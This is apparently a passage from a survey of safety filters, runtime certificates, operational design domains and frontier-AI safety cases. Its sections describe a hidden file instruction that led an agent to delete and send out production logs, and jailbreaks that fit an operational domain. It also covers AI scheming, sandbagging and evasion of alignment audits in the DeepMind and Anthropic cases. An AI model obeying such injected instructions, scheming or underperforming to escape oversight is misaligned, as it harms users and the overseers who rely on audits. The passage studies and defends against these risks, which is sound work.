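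Even a proof for a real model would be only as reliable as its definition of failure. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) presents a mathematical check of whether a guardrail classifier recognises all of a specified region of harmful content. Every classifier tested, including one based on Llama-3.1-8B, had "safety holes" that could let harmful content through. If the classifier used to define a safe set has such a hole, the set can include harmful text no matter how accurately the value function is computed.

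### ReGuard and the outcomes of an agent's actions

An agent's actions can do harm that is not visible in its text: "steer left" is a harmless phrase, but it may send a car into a wall. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines failure by what happens in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget. The paper's system, ReGuard, is a safety filter for agents based on language models.

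The filter uses a latent state that encodes the agent's recent observations and actions. Pandya and colleagues define the *maximal latent safe set*, which is the viability kernel in latent space, as the latent states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. They assume that each latent state corresponds to one state of the world. If the agent can't tell two situations apart, a cautious definition would require safety in both.

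ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that Pandya and colleagues trained with the discounted safety recursion. Unlike BRT-Align's recursion, this one includes the maximum over actions, so it estimates which failures are avoidable. ReGuard scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is too low, ReGuard replaces the action with its own fallback, the action with the highest score.

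In the driving test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles. It couldn't stop, so refusing to act was not a safe option. The language model received a text description of the scene and chose every half second to steer left, steer right or go straight. When ReGuard's fallback policy drove the car alone, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A policy trained with access to the exact state succeeded in 85.2 per cent and failed in 13.2 per cent, so working from text lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. The best of five general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, without special training, succeeded in 39.5 per cent.

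ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its driving. Pandya and colleagues tested the monitor by letting each proposed action happen and then having the fallback policy try to recover. The monitor correctly approved 99 per cent of the actions from which the fallback policy could recover, but it also approved 44 per cent of those that led to failure. It overestimates the fallback policy's ability to recover, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety filter.

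The experiments also show why a filter has to predict several steps ahead. Pandya and colleagues trained another monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. They paired it with a recovery policy that succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs when it drove for the whole run. As a fallback, the same policy barely improved the agent's success rate, because the monitor usually detected danger too late to save the car. ReGuard did better with all three agents it protected and needed no retraining for the larger ones.

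The shopping test had a much simpler safe set. The agent could remove up to five items from a cart, and the total had to be no more than $50 at checkout. If removing items is the only way to reduce the bill, we can work out the viability kernel by hand. A cart is safe if the agent has time to remove enough of the most expensive items to bring the total to $50 or less. For instance, a cart with items at $30, $25, $20, $15, $12, $10 and $8 is safe with three removals left, because the total can fall to $45. With two left, the lowest possible total is $65, so failure is unavoidable.

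ReGuard stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts, as did the general-purpose model GPT-4o. The untrained version of ReGuard's model did so for five. A difference of two carts could easily be chance, so this test shows that the method can run on a web page but provides little evidence of how much it helps.

In a third test, the language model could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. With ReGuard's advice, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a driver that did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, the rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. ReGuard got the correct steering direction from the exact-state policy in these runs, so the test measured only how well ReGuard could persuade the driver.

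Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee for ReGuard. They also note that training requires a simulator with reliable information about harm, which many tasks lack, and that the definition of failure is fixed in advance. Tabbara and colleagues tried to avoid a fixed definition for robots with their language-conditioned filter, but collisions remained frequent.

### Certificates that leave out the language model

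Some researchers obtain guarantees by including only the language model's surroundings in the state and treating the model as a controller that might take any action.

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a robot that follows a language model's plans. For each step of a plan, a program uses recorded movements to compute a region that contains every place the robot could be. If the region touches an obstacle, the program adjusts the plan or returns to an earlier safe one. The guarantee assumes that the obstacles stand still, that the robot senses them immediately and can brake to a stop, and that the recordings are enough to bound how sharply its motion can vary. It covers only collisions, so the robot could still deliver the wrong medicine.

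*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) extends the idea to software agents. It replaces the growing transcript with a few yes-or-no facts. In the paper's file-system test, these include whether the agent is in a protected directory, has permission to write and has received confirmation. The facts have only finitely many combinations, so a program can go through all of them, as in Saint-Pierre's algorithm.

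The program calculates an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps. With no steps left, the bound *V* is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. With *k* steps left, it is

*V*ₖ(*s*) = max over permitted actions of max over plausible *q* of Σ *q*(*s*′)*V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′),

where *q* is a set of probabilities for the possible next states *s*′. The program assumes that the agent picks the most dangerous permitted action and that the outcomes have the worst probabilities that the agent's past logs cannot rule out. If the bound for the starting state is too high, it forbids more actions and calculates again.

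The plausible probabilities lie within a distance *β* of the frequencies in the logs:

*β* = √((2/*n*) ln((2ᵐ − 2)*R*/*δ*)).

Here *n* is the number of observations of an action in a given state, *m* is the number of possible outcomes, *R* is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, harmless and harmful, and that *R* is 100 and *δ* is 0.05. After 1,000 observations, all harmless, the program must still allow for a 6.4 per cent chance of harm. After 10,000 harmless observations, it must allow for a 2 per cent chance. If the logs contain too few observations of the action, the program treats the worst possible outcome as certain.

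The resulting certificate applies to every agent that can use only the permitted actions, so a developer can replace the language model without repeating the calculation. The certificate is a probabilistic version of the invariance kernel.

Baheri and Wei first checked the method on a small grid where they knew the exact risk. One certificate gave a bound of 7.2 per cent, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. The true risk also stayed below the bound for all 200 other datasets they generated. The drawback was that the filter forbade about half of the available state-action pairs.

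In the file-system test, the logs came from a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A method that relied on the observed frequencies therefore certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked the adversary by forbidding only 4.2 per cent of the state-action pairs.

They then let language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, control the file system. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. Without the filter, this attack succeeded against the largest model in 31 of 39 episodes. With the filter, there were no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes across seven controllers. The largest model completed its task as often with the filter as without it, in 55.3 per cent of episodes. The 3-billion-parameter model's completion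 rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent, because after a refusal it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

The certificate assumes that the chosen facts include everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei can test this assumption on the logs, and the test detected a problem when they removed the fact about confirmation. But passing the test does not prove that the list of facts is complete. A designer can allow for some error, but the allowance grows with every step. If the missing history can shift the outcome probabilities by a total of 0.02, the bound for a ten-step task rises by up to 10 percentage points, twice the entire risk Baheri and Wei allowed in the file-system test.

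The designer also has to know every possible result of each action. Stopping must always be safe, which is reasonable for a file system but not for a moving car. The certificate also does not cover harm that the facts do not describe, such as false figures in a file that the agent had permission to change.

### Estimated and certified sets

A safe set is *certified* if someone has proved that a system starting in it stays safe, or has limited risk, under stated assumptions. It is *estimated* if its boundary comes from a learned function without such a proof. Some methods provide neither kind of set, because they evaluate the current text or the next token and don't identify the starting conditions from which the system stays safe.

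| Method | Kind of safe starting set | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align | Estimated | Where the unsteered model stays inoffensive |
| ReGuard | Estimated | Where some policy can avoid failure |
| Safety polytope, CBF-LLM, BarrierSteer | Neither | Which embeddings or tokens are acceptable now |
| Soatto and colleagues | Neither | Which meanings a user can reach |
| Singh and colleagues | Certified | An idealised model with a filter |
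| Hafez and colleagues | Certified | The robot's movement, whatever the model plans |
| Baheri and Wei | Certified, with a risk limit | Any agent restricted to the permitted actions |

A developer could turn an estimated set into a statistically certified one by testing it on fresh random samples, and Pandya and colleagues suggest a test of this kind for ReGuard. BRT-Align would probably fail a strict test of this kind. With its detection rates on Llama2-7b and 14 per cent of answers offensive, about one in 300 accepted answers would be offensive. We would expect about 46 failures in a test of 13,809 accepted answers, but guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 at the confidence level used earlier would require none. BRT-Align might pass with a stricter alarm threshold, but it would then reject even more harmless answers, and the guarantee would still not cover prompts chosen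 by an attacker.

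## Operational design domains and how they differ from computed safe sets

Engineers of automated vehicles and aircraft declare an operational design domain (ODD), then collect evidence that the system works inside it. They rarely compute a safe starting set for a whole system, because too many things on a real road or in real airspace affect safety.

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces its wording: an ODD consists of the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or feature is "specifically designed to function". The conditions can require particular traffic or road features. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples, a feature that drives only in slow traffic on well-maintained motorways in fair weather, and a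 driverless vehicle that stays within a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

This definition refers to what the designers intended. If they designed a car to drive in rain, rain is in its ODD, even if the car drives badly in it.

### How engineers write an ODD

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an operational design domain into two parts. The *taxonomy* lists the parameters and their permitted ranges. The *ontology* describes how the parameters depend on one another. For example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility.

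Suppose the braking car from the earlier examples can detect an obstacle 50 metres ahead. A short ODD entry for it might look like this:

| Parameter | Permitted condition |
|---|---|
| Road | Motorway with separate carriageways |
| Lane markings | Visible on both sides |
| Light | Daylight |
| Surface | Dry or wet, without snow or ice |
| Speed | 0 to 24 metres per second |
| Speed and surface | At most 17 metres per second if the surface is wet |

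The last row is the ontology, and the rest is the taxonomy. The car needs about 48 metres to stop from 24 metres per second on a dry road or from 17 metres per second on a wet one, so in both cases it can stop for an obstacle it has just detected. Without the last row, the entry would permit 24 metres per second on a wet road, where the car needs 96 metres to stop.

A real entry for an operational design domain (ODD) is much longer. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), published as ISO 34503, sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy and for the format of an ODD that uses it. Under scenery alone, the standard separates zones from the drivable area, which it describes by type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. iTeh's *Road Vehicles*, a retailer's summary, says the standard applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, at which a system does all the driving but only under certain conditions.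 A level 5 system can by definition drive everywhere, so its ODD has no limits.

The standards body ASAM published version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025. The format uses YAML, a plain-text notation readable by both people and programs, so a program could check whether a recorded drive stayed inside the ODD. Some researchers instead represent an ODD as a flat-sided shape in a space with one dimension per parameter. Christensen and colleagues point out that such shapes cannot represent curved relations, such as the one between speed and stopping distance.

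A wide ODD can make a system too cautious. If the ODD allowed 24 metres per second on any surface and the software used a single stopping distance, that distance would have to be 96 metres, even on a dry road. Some engineers therefore divide an ODD into *micro-ODDs*, smaller parts with their own bounds on quantities such as grip. With separate micro-ODDs for wet and dry roads, the software could use 48 metres on dry roads.

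An ordinary ODD also leaves out how often each condition occurs, so a test that covers the whole ODD may not predict how well a system will do in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses the opposite mixture measures 86 per cent. Both tests cover the whole ODD, but in Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the accuracy would be 90.7 per cent.

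Wiesbrock's remedy is to add probabilities to the ODD. An engineer specifies how common each condition is and how some conditions affect others, and a program calculates how common each combination is. Testers can then draw a representative sample of combinations, which Wiesbrock demonstrates for obstacle detection on railways. Such a sample supports a claim about the average failure rate. Like the sampling guarantees for learned safe sets, that claim can fail if an attacker chooses a rare combination every time.

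### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "operational design domain" (ODD) more narrowly than car makers do. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA calls the operating conditions of a whole system its *operational domain* and uses "ODD" for those of the machine-learning component inside it. The ODD needs to be more detailed because engineers use it to choose training data and to monitor inputs in flight. For a component that works from camera images, the ODD might include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration, none of which would appear in a description of the aircraft.

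The component's ranges can also be narrower than the aircraft's, for instance if the component works poorly in weather that the aircraft can handle. Occasionally they are wider, because training on a broader range can improve the component. EASA expects an applicant to define the parameters, trace them to the operational domain where possible, and plan how the system will monitor its ODD and detect unfamiliar inputs. Experts should then check that the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete.

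Completeness is the hardest of these demands. Stefani (2026) describes it as proof that the applicant has verified the system across all relevant operating conditions, with no gaps. The paper observes that an ODD is often "a mere list" that gives no practical way to demonstrate this. Ten parameters with ten ranges each have ten billion combinations. The same exponential growth limits computing kernels on a grid, so replacing the kernel with a list does not avoid the problem if someone has to verify the whole list.

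Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define operational design domains, and offers a tabular language for writing them down.

The rules are still developing. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026 it published a proposed new issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). At a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) summarised what it wants from developers as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The developer still declares the domain before providing this evidence.

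### An ODD derived from data

Experts can often state the range of each parameter but may not know how the parameters depend on one another, especially when weather is involved. Christensen and colleagues therefore derive an ODD from records of a system's operation.

Each recorded operating condition becomes an *anchor point*. Around the anchor, a program places a bell-shaped function *α*ᵢ(*x*), which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. Statisticians call these functions kernels, but they have nothing to do with viability kernels. The program combines them into a single *affinity* for any condition *x*:

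*α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − *α*ᵢ(*x*)),

where ∏ means multiplying over all the anchors. The same formula gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. If *x* has two neighbours with values of 0.5 and 0.6, and no others nearby, its affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity is at least a threshold *ζ*. Many moderately close anchors can together reach this threshold. If *ζ* is 0.9923, seven anchors with values of 0.5 give an affinity of 0.9922, which is just too low, but eight give 0.9961. The bells are wider where anchors are close together, to bridge the gaps, and narrower around isolated anchors. The program first removes duplicates, because recording the same condition a thousand times doesn't show that the system has operated in a wider range of conditions.

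Christensen and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the threshold, with an allowed error rate of 10 per cent, so a new record from the same source has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling outside the ODD. This guarantee does not limit how often the method accepts conditions that should be outside the ODD.

To reduce wrong acceptances, the designer can supply *excluded points*, conditions known to lie outside the ODD. The program finds the excluded point with the highest affinity, narrows the bell that contributes most to that affinity, and repeats until every excluded point's affinity is below a chosen limit. Regions without excluded points don't get this protection.

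### The collision-avoidance test

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. One advises on climbing and descending, and the other on turning. Earlier research had defined an ODD for each, so the results could be compared with a known answer. The vertical system's known ODD covers altitude differences of up to 3,000 feet, climbs and descents of up to 3,000 feet per minute, up to 40 seconds until the aircraft are closest, and nine possible values for the system's previous advice.

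They then classified a million test points for each system. In the table, *precision* is the share of accepted points that lie in the known ODD, and *recall* is the share of points in the known ODD that the method accepts.

| System | Anchor points | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 622,110 | 0.9923 | above 0.99 | 0.592 |
| Horizontal | 385,925 | 0.9861 | above 0.99 | 0.461 |

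The method almost never accepted a point outside the known ODD, but it missed 41 per cent of the points inside it for the vertical system and 54 per cent for the horizontal one. Christensen and colleagues explain that the recorded states did not cover large parts of the known ODDs. These misses are consistent with the 10 per cent budget because it applies only to new records like the old ones, and half of the test points were instead spread evenly over slightly enlarged ranges.

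The high precision was not very hard to achieve, since accepting every test point would already have given a precision of 0.789 for the vertical system and 0.738 for the horizontal one. Each known ODD is also a simple box defined by ranges, so the method could only make mistakes just outside a face of the box.

A region with a hole is a better test. Christensen and colleagues removed all the vertical system's anchors in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in altitude and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. They measured how often each method wrongly accepted new points from the hole. The simplest method, a *convex hull*, draws the smallest shape without dents or holes around all the anchors.

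| Method | Share of excluded region accepted |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.547 |
| Affinity, without excluded points | 0.042 |
| Affinity, with excluded points | 0.0055 |

The affinity method therefore follows the shape of the data much better than a convex hull does. Even with excluded points, it still accepted about one point in 180, because it controls the affinity only at the points the designer supplies.

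The original data contained 62,192 records from the excluded region. The method treated the region as outside the ODD only because people had decided to remove those records. If they had kept the records, the ODD would have included states a few seconds from a possible collision, because such states were common in the data. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their ODD reflects "where operational data are dense", not where operation is safe. It therefore includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and omits safe ones that don't. They recommend using the result as one piece of evidence in a broader safety case.

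### How an ODD differs from a kernel

An ODD mostly describes a system's surroundings, while a viability kernel describes the system's state, but their variables can overlap. Many ODDs include speed, and the known ODD for vertical collision avoidance consists almost entirely of the positions and movements of the two aircraft. A control theorist can also include an outside condition, such as road grip, in the state. The variables alone therefore don't show whether a set is an ODD or a viability kernel.

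More importantly, engineers declare an ODD, but they derive a kernel from what would happen after each state. The vertical system's known ODD includes two aircraft at the same altitude with zero seconds until they are closest, when no climb or descent can add any separation. The ODD reasonably includes this state because the component should still give sensible output there, so being in the ODD doesn't guarantee that the system can avoid harm. Conversely, a car parked in snow may be outside its ODD and still be safe.

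The affinity has the same limitation. Christensen and colleagues suggest that a system could issue warnings as its affinity falls, before it leaves the ODD. The safety value function could be used similarly, since it also falls as a system approaches a boundary. But the affinity measures only how closely current conditions resemble recorded ones, so an affinity of 0.995 doesn't show whether the car can stop in time. A safety value of 12 metres means that the car can stop with 12 metres to spare.

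An ODD also stays the same when the controller changes, unless someone edits it. If an update makes the car brake more gently, the set of states from which the deployed software keeps the car safe shrinks. The viability kernel doesn't reflect this either, because it is computed for the best available braking. An engineer therefore has to recompute the safe starting set for the new software.

An ODD is often easier to check during operation than a kernel. A clock, a satellite receiver and a rain sensor can confirm several of its conditions, and both ISO 34503 and EASA's guidance cover monitoring. To check whether it is inside a kernel, a system must measure its state accurately, and someone must already have computed the kernel. The car needs only distance, speed and grip for this, but the check may be impossible for a system with many variables.

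Some ODD conditions are hard to check too. A camera image may not show whether lane markings are good enough or how slippery a wet road is. A developer could train a neural network to estimate these conditions, but Christensen and colleagues avoid learned detectors in their method because such a detector would need its own ODD.

### A kernel for each operating condition

Engineers can use an ODD and a kernel together. Let *e* be an operating condition, such as a dry or wet road, and let *K*(*e*) be the viability kernel when that condition holds. The safety claim then covers a set of pairs:

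*S* = {(*e*, *x*) : *e* is in the ODD and *x* is in *K*(*e*)}.

For the braking car, *K*(dry) contains the states with *v*² ≤ 12*d*, and *K*(wet) contains those with *v*² ≤ 6*d*. In terms of assume-guarantee contracts, the designer assumes the condition *e* and guarantees that the system will stay out of the failure set. Micro-ODDs fit this scheme well because each can have its own kernel.

The set *S* is correct only if the condition stays the same. Suppose the car is 60 metres from an obstacle on a dry road, travelling at 24 metres per second, when rain begins and the grip drops at once. On the dry road, it could have stopped with 12 metres to spare. On the wet road, even with full braking, it will hit the obstacle at almost 15 metres per second. The car was in *K*(dry) but is not in *K*(wet), although neither its distance nor its speed changed suddenly.

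The ODD entry for this car does not prevent the crash. It permits wet roads only at up to 17 metres per second, so the car, travelling at 24, leaves its ODD the moment the surface becomes wet. Slowing to 17 on the wet road takes 2.3 seconds and 48 metres. An ODD that excluded wet roads would give the same result, since the rain would still take the car outside it. The designer therefore has to choose starting states from which the car can cope with the change, using any fallback it has after leaving the ODD.

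How far away the car must be depends on how much warning it gets. If a forecast guarantees that the road will stay dry for a certain time, the car can use that time to brake at the dry rate. The table gives the distance it needs at 24 metres per second if it starts braking as soon as the warning arrives.

| Seconds before the road becomes wet | Distance needed (metres) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96 |
| 1 | 75 |
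| 2 | 60 |
| 3 | 51 |
| 4 or more | 48 |

With two seconds' warning, the car slows to 12 metres per second over the first 36 metres and then needs exactly the remaining 24 metres to stop on the wet surface. With no warning, it always needs 96 metres, so a separate micro-ODD for dry roads brings no benefit.

So the designer needs to know which conditions can follow which, and how quickly. The ODD entry above doesn't include this information because its ranges and relations describe only one moment at a time. Christensen and colleagues leave conditions that change over time for future work.

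For the car, it's enough to start in *K*(wet), because a state that is safe on a wet road is also safe on a dry one. In general, though, a state can belong to the kernel of every condition and still not survive a change between them. Suppose a sailing boat can only move with the wind, at 10 kilometres per hour. One harbour is 10 kilometres to the east, another is 10 kilometres to the west, and a storm will arrive in an hour. A steady wind towards either harbour gets the boat there just in time. But if the wind reverses after half an hour, the boat will be back at its starting point when the storm arrives.

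The designer can handle a changing condition by treating it as part of the state and its changes as a disturbance. The robust kernel of this enlarged system contains the pairs (*e*, *x*) of condition and original state from which the controller can keep the system safe through every permitted change. Distinguishing three kinds of weather would triple the number of pairs, but a continuous condition, such as grip, adds a dimension to the grid.

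### Operational design domains for general AI systems

General-purpose AI models do not have a road type or a range of weather, so people who want to write ODDs for them need other categories. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general model across every possible use, and that trying to do so first would go against established safety practice. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not aircraft in general. Khlaaf therefore proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, based on an ODD with five categories:

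- **Application:** the field of use, such as law, finance or human health.
- **Users and agents:** everyone involved, from end users to the people who label training data and those whom the model's output describes.
- **Vector:** the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data, the model or its interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** traits such as age, disability and religion.
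- **Assets:** things of value to the organisation, such as data, money and computing power.

These categories help an assessor search for risks systematically, but they don't set limits the way a speed range does. "Human health" covers both a model that explains a leaflet and one that chooses a drug dose, although Khlaaf encourages developers to add finer categories. Two of the five categories, protected characteristics and assets, also serve a different purpose from a car's ODD. They describe who or what the system might harm, which control theorists would use to define the failure set.

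*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes something more exact for agents that work inside companies, an *Agent Operational Envelope* with five parts. The paper illustrates these parts with an agent that checks transactions for money laundering.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Flag a transaction, file a report or escalate a case, but not approve a loan |
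| Subject areas | Money laundering, customer identity and sanctions |
| Safety properties | Never tell customers about a suspicious-activity report on them |
| Regulations | US rules on financial reporting |
| Autonomy level | Acts within set bounds and escalates when uncertain |

A run of the agent complies with the envelope if every step uses a permitted action, stays within the subject areas, and satisfies all the safety properties and regulations. A program could check some of this, which makes the envelope more useful than a list of topics. But checking each step shows only whether the agent has broken a rule so far, not whether it can still avoid breaking one later. Suppose the agent must file a report within 15 days and must first verify the customer's identity, which takes three days. An agent that hasn't started the verification by day 13 has broken no rule, but it can no longer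 meet the deadline without skipping the identity check. The envelope defines the constraint set, and someone would still have to compute the kernel inside it.

Tuan and Sanyal generate test scenarios from structured descriptions of each industry and its regulations. In a pilot with 1,800 scenarios, their method covered 48.3 per cent of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1 per cent for a common method based on invented typical users. Its advantage over asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. More than half of the requirements went untested even though the pilot had a written list of them. EASA asks aircraft developers to demonstrate completeness, which would be much harder for an agent whose operating conditions nobody has listed.

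The safety researchers Ryan and McDermid raise the more basic objection that the domain people describe may not match what a learned component responds to. Wiesbrock mentions a well-known case in which a neural network classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon after researchers changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Both pictures would fit an ODD entry such as "pandas in daylight", but the network classified only the original correctly. EASA's extra parameters for blur and contrast help when engineers know which image properties affect the component, but the engineers may not know all of them.

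Even ordinary software can depend on a condition that nobody thought to list. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule had removed the accents from Vietnamese names. "Screening customers against sanctions lists" accurately described the agent's task but did not indicate that spelling mattered. An entry for a language model, such as "medical questions from adults, in English", has the same weakness. It covers both an ordinary question and a carefully worded jailbreak, although the model may answer the first safely and the second dangerously.

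## How safety cases for frontier AI state the conditions they cover

An operational design domain lists conditions but doesn't include an argument that a system is safe under them. A safety case contains that argument, but its conditions can be harder to find. Some may be in the main claim, others in a description of the system, and the rest may be unwritten assumptions.

### The parts of a safety case

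Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in a notation such as Goal Structuring Notation or Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A top claim rests on smaller claims, and evidence supports the smallest ones. Here is a simple case for the car with gentle braking software.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | States what the case should establish | The car will not hit a fixed obstacle |
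| Context | Describes the system and its surroundings | Current software, speeds up to 20 metres per second, obstacle at least 50 metres ahead |
| Argument | Explains why the smaller claims support the top one | A car that slows by 4 metres per second every second stops within 50 metres |
| Evidence | Supports the smaller claims | Brake tests |
| Assumption | Something the case takes as true | No slope is steeper than one in ten |
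| Defeater | A reason the argument might fail | Brakes weaken when they get hot |

The designer could answer this defeater with tests showing that hot brakes are still strong enough and leave the claim as it is, or restrict the claim to cool brakes, which adds a condition that somebody has to check. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), if a defeater remains in a safety-critical case, someone should assess the remaining risk and accept it.

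Feakins and colleagues quote two definitions of a safety case for frontier AI, both from influential 2024 papers. Clymer and colleagues defined a safety case as a structured explanation of why a system probably won't do significant harm in the setting where its developer deploys it. Buhl and colleagues defined it as an argument that a system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way".

Like the older definition from other industries, both definitions leave open how precisely to describe the setting. "A given way" could mean one team's coding assistant or a release to the general public. Clymer and colleagues do limit the claim to a period of time, the "deployment window", and indicate that they mean harm on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

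### DeepMind's scheming inability case

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the frontier model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Its top claim is that "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm even if it had such misaligned goals, so DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the model's goals are good.

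The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, a working knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, judging by five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

DeepMind estimated how stealthy a model would need to be by comparing it with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need to be just as skilled to do so. The claim therefore holds only if people oversee the model at least as effectively as they oversee each other. DeepMind acknowledged that this condition might fail, because reviewers may face large volumes of AI-written code and companies have economic reasons to oversee models less.

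Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the case from outside DeepMind. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the meaning of the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end.

### What the reviewers could not determine

The reviewers could not tell which system the claim was about. "AI model X" might mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory, guardrails and *scaffold*, the software that lets it work as an agent. The reviewers wrote their own description of a realistic deployment, with eleven components, including the people who assign and check the work. DeepMind's tests mainly examined one of these components, the language model.

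A model that shows little situational awareness or stealth by itself may have more of both as part of an agent. A prompt or memory store can give the model information about its surroundings, and a scaffold can combine actions that each look harmless into a harmful sequence. A description of the starting conditions that omits these components is therefore incomplete.

The setting is just as unclear. DeepMind wrote that the case covers "internal deployment", which could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome, so deployment across the company would expose far more people and systems to a failure. The case also doesn't specify which teams would use the model, for what tasks, or who would oversee them.

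"Severe harm" had no definition either. In another paper, DeepMind left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. But it did not tie this time limit to a measurable criterion or specify what behaviour would show that the case had expired. The reviewers point out that developers are working to improve abilities that help a model to scheme, such as planning and understanding what other people believe. Ordinary product development could therefore invalidate the case before the four months are over.

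The reviewers also questioned the comparison with employees. Two software failures caused large losses without involving exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

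Both incidents show that ordinary checks can let through a single change that causes enormous damage. They were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could escape detection, and only the CrowdStrike incident clearly reaches the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. They are still relevant to DeepMind's top claim, which, as worded, covers accidental harm as well as scheming.

The tests also covered less than the claim. About nine of the eleven situational awareness tests measured essentially the same ability, noticing that a task is impossible without changing a configuration file. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately support a claim about the model's behavior on those tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in deployment.

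How serious these gaps are depends on what the safety case was for. The documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the reviewers could not determine whether DeepMind used it to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be too strict for a research paper. They also found it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

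For several defeaters, the reviewers recommend either more evidence or a narrower claim. For example, DeepMind could limit the case to environments with specified oversight and treat it as inapplicable elsewhere. More generally, the reviewers want developers to state the exact system version, who may use it and for what, its tools and network access, and what changes would invalidate the case.

### Anthropic's list of conditions

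The *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) assesses the risk that the model Claude Opus 4 would take misaligned actions of its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It doesn't cover threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and listed thirteen claims that the conclusion depends on, each with examples of what would call it into doubt.

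Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, contains a similar list. Anthropic dropped one claim and added another, so there are still thirteen. Several of the claims refer to an *alignment audit*, a set of tests and investigations used to look for dangerous goals and behaviour.

| Condition | Example of what would call it into doubt | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|
| Every widely used new model has had an audit | A newly trained version goes into broad use | Yes, with an exemption for most changes that use under 5% of the original fine-tuning compute |
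| No known dangerous goals beyond those discussed | A new audit finds some | No |
| The audit can detect dangerous goals | A deliberately misaligned test model gets past it | Partly |
| Tests can detect abilities such as deception | A new method more than halves a model's failure rate at sabotage | Yes |
| No new abilities that undermine the audit | Reasoning improves by three months of early-2025 progress | Roughly |
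| The model is not suspiciously weak | Its performance peaks early in fine-tuning, then declines without explanation | Partly |
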